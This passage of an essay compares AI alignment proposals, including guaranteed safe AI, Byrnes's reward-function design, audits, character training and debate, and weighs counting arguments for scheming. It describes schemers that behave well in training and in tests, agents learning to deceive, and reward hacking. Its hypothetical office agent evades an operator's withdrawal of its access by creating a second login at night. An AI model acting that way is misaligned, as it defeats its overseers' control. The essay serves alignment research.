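If the heuristics view is right, the predictor may also be unreliable exactly where a guardrail matters. A network can predict very well on average and still have large gaps, as the taxi networks did when their usual streets were closed. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the single best solution of its training problem, and in the long run it may. An agent could submit many versions of a harmful plan until the guardrail misjudged one. The guardrail would still be a useful second check in situations similar to its training data.

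### Checking plans against an explicit model

Other researchers want to check plans more formally, an approach called guaranteed safe AI. Engineers would build an explicit world model and write a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A separate program, the verifier, would then try to prove that a proposed plan meets the specification in that model, or at least that the chance of failure is below some limit.

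This requires very little of the system that proposes the plans, because the verifier checks only the plan. The system could be a clean planner, a bundle of heuristics or a schemer. The engineers build the separation outside the network, so they don't have to find one inside it. But they have to build a world model that includes everything that matters, which is much easier for a warehouse than for an economy.

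The proof can't tell them whether they have succeeded. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan has at most a 1% chance of causing an accident, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important. If the plan could then fail every time, the guarantee is only that the overall risk is below

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 6\%.$$

If the engineers use a trained network as the world model, they also face the problem of the robot that couldn't tell rooms with apples from rooms with bread. A specification about bread would be useless in a model that couldn't distinguish them.

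### Brain-like agents

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies agents whose designers would give them a distinct source of values. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view that the brain consists of two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts out knowing little and learns from experience, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals, priorities and rewards that shape this learning.

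In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) expects that future AI systems may combine a reward function written by programmers with a value function learned by the agent. The agent would use the value function to estimate how good possible plans are and choose among them. Outer and inner misalignment then have literal meanings. Outer misalignment is a reward function that rewards the wrong things, and inner misalignment is a value function that departs from the reward function.

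One of his examples is a person who avoids an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the brain's reward system would reward taking it. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so they are in effect editing their own reward function. A programmer would be alarmed to see an AI system do this, although it is admirable in a person.

The example also shows why the dependence on separability is only partial. Programmers can read and replace the reward function, but the agent plans with its value function, which they control only through training. The reward corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory.

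Byrnes sees risks in training the value function both too much and too little. With too much training, the agent may learn to exploit errors in the reward function, for example by kidnapping people's families to force them to give positive feedback. With too little, its values depend on accidents of its early experience. He has no neat solution. He has also suggested that engineers could find a concept in the agent's world model and set its value by hand, which is a form of retargeting where the place to make the change is already known.

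If the learned values were a set of contextual preferences, setting one of them by hand might have only a local effect. Most of the programme would still be useful, because designers would still need to know which rewards produce which preferences. In a companion post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes warns that aligning agents of this kind is very different from aligning today's language models, and much harder.

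### Audits, tests and character training

An audit for hidden objectives needs the model to have a disposition stable enough for an auditor to recognise. The auditor doesn't have to locate that disposition in the network, and the best tools in *AuditBench* didn't. If the model is a bundle of heuristics, the auditor may find several local tendencies and wrongly report one as the model's objective, or miss a tendency that few situations trigger. A list of situations in which the model behaves badly would still be valuable.

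Ordinary behavioural tests depend on even fewer assumptions. They only require test situations that resemble the ones the system will meet. Suppose a model has a harmful heuristic that 1 situation in 10,000 triggers. A thousand random tests have about a 10% chance of finding it, and testers need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A model with a single coherent goal could be harder to test, because it might recognise the tests and behave well in all of them. Hubinger therefore wants researchers to look inside models too. He argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned in a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about it.

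Character training tries to give a model a broad set of good traits instead of a precise objective. Hubinger hopes to teach models what an aligned model is like, then train them on the traits that are easiest to check so that they pick up the others too. He cites an experiment that did this with bad traits. Researchers trained a model on documents about an AI system that exploits the biases of reward models, then trained it to show some of the behaviours the documents described. It picked up the others without further training.

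Character training benefits if traits are not separable, because it relies on a change in one spreading to the rest. Emergent misalignment shows that such spreading is possible, but also that bad traits can spread this way. The failed attempt to use documents to make reward hacking harmless suggests that designers can't always choose which traits go together. If dispositions are instead specific to particular situations, character training will improve a model only in situations similar to its training.

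### Debate and partial information

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or another model judges between them. Each debater gets a reward for winning, in the hope that it will expose mistakes and lies in the other's case. The debaters must be good at finding flaws, but they could find them by heuristics or by search. Heuristics might fail on unfamiliar subjects, where people need the most help.

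Wentworth dislikes schemes like debate because they set one system that nobody understands against another. But Shah pointed out in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that debaters can use partial evidence about each other, even if it shows only which of an opponent's neurons were active. Retargeting can't use partial evidence. Shah added that whether this reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on one's other assumptions.

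Weak interpretability could also help without a debate. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes a detector for undesirable traits in whatever character a language model is playing, which doesn't require finding or changing the model's objective. The user would ignore a "supervillain" warning while the model writes a comic, but would discard the text and start again if the warning came on while the model was planning a disarmament conference.

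The detector has to catch nearly every bad output, but false alarms are acceptable. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is bad, and the detector flags 99% of bad outputs and 5% of harmless ones. Then only one output in a million is bad and unflagged, but there are about 500 false alarms for every bad output the detector catches. The post raises the question of who will check the flagged outputs, because human review would make the system slow and expensive. Discarding every flagged output automatically would avoid this, but the comic would be lost.

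The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it assumes | What fails if agents are bundles of heuristics | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong dependence on an objective** | | | |
| Retargeting a search | Engineers can find and replace the search's target | The edit works only in some situations | Limited redirection |
| Outer and inner alignment, original version | The network has an objective to compare with the training score | The comparison | The problems of oversight and generalisation |
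| **Dependence on a world model** | | | |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Researchers can find what the network knows and translate it | The network may have no single belief to report | Checks on particular facts |
| Scientist AI | Designers can build a predictor in which no goals form | Predictions in unfamiliar situations | A second opinion in familiar ones |
| Verifying plans | Engineers can build an accurate model outside the planner | Little, unless the model is itself a network | A guarantee as good as the model |
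| **Partial dependence** | | | |
| Audits for hidden objectives | The model has stable dispositions | A single description of its aim | A list of risky situations |
| Byrnes's programme | Designers write the reward function, and the agent learns a value function | Setting one value for every situation | Choosing rewards to shape values |
| **Little dependence** | | | |
| Behavioural testing | Tests resemble real use | Detection of rarely triggered behaviour | Estimates of common behaviour |
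| Character training | Good traits tend to spread | Spread to very different situations | Better behaviour near the training data |
| Debate | Debaters can expose each other's errors | Skill on unfamiliar subjects | Debate on familiar ones, with any internal evidence |

### Counting arguments for scheming

Separability also matters to some arguments that AI systems will be dangerous. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting training to produce one. A system that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as completing its tasks. But almost any goal that extends beyond training, from making paperclips to proving theorems, gives a system a reason to behave well in training. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to good behaviour without it, so, other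 things being equal, training will more often produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't generalise. They discuss a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer every question while getting all 992 examples right is

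$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}.$$

Nearly all the functions that fit the training data give wrong answers to nearly all the other questions, yet the network learned to add, so training clearly doesn't pick among them at random. Hubinger agreed that counting functions was a mistake, but said his own arguments concerned settings of a network's parameters, or programs weighted by their length. Nobody yet understands the space of parameter settings well enough to do that count for a real network.

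Even if we count the right thing, the argument also depends on separability. It varies the goal while holding competence fixed, which assumes that every goal could be combined with the same planning ability without requiring anything extra.

An invented calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose training favours short descriptions, so that each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular agent. All agents share the same planner. An honest goal takes 15 bits to specify, and there are 1,000 scheming goals that take 20 bits each. The odds in favour of a schemer are then

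$$\frac{1000 \times 2^{-20}}{2^{-15}} \approx 31.$$

If agents are messy, a different goal also needs different heuristics. If specifying those heuristics takes another 10 bits for each scheming goal, the odds of a schemer fall by a factor of 1,024, to about 33 to 1 against.

The actual number of extra bits needed to specify a schemer could be much larger than 10 or close to zero. A schemer could reuse nearly all of an honest system's skills, since both have to do well in training, and it might need only a little reasoning to conclude that cooperating serves its goal. The counting argument is therefore weak unless someone can estimate the number of extra bits, but a messy agent could still scheme.

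### Any goal with any level of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis doesn't need separability if it is only a claim about which agents are possible. Designers could in principle build a different agent for each goal, with its own knowledge and heuristics. Even an enormous table of responses could produce competent behavior toward any goal. The possibility of such agents is enough to refute the idea that a very intelligent system would have to be good.

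Some people draw the stronger conclusion that training a system to be capable gives no evidence about what it will want. This conclusion does require goals to be separable from skills, or nearly so. If the two develop together, the training tasks are evidence about the goals, and designers can't treat every goal as equally likely. A system that learned its skills by selling insurance would probably acquire many tendencies related to selling insurance and few related to paperclips. Those tendencies might still include harmful ones, such as misleading customers.

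### How messy agents can be dangerous

An agent can do great harm without having one overall goal. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that only imitated human aims and ways of thinking could become more capable than people, because it could run many copies of itself and share information between them very quickly. If it also had ordinary human moral flaws or an ordinary instinct for self-preservation, it could be a serious danger.

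Habits that help with many tasks could be especially dangerous. Turner expects agents to store the rule that dying is bad so that they don't have to work it out again for every plan. Byrnes describes how an agent could learn to deceive in the same way. If the reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. An agent that repeatedly benefits from breaking rules unnoticed learns that doing so is good.

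Suppose an office agent has learned to finish its jobs, keep its access to the accounts and avoid setting off alarms. Its operator decides to withdraw its access halfway through a job. The agent creates a second login late at night, when fewer people are checking, so that it can keep working. Each habit makes the others more harmful, even though the agent has no plan to take over the company. An engineer who found and removed one habit would still have to deal with the other two.

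Longer tasks could make such agents less messy. Hubinger is most worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gaining resources and influence, such as running a business. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance that such training would cause catastrophic misalignment. He thinks enough of it would probably produce coherent agents with long-term goals, and that most of these agents would pretend to be aligned in order to keep their goals. Designers who rely on a system's messiness for safety would therefore need to check whether further training was removing it.
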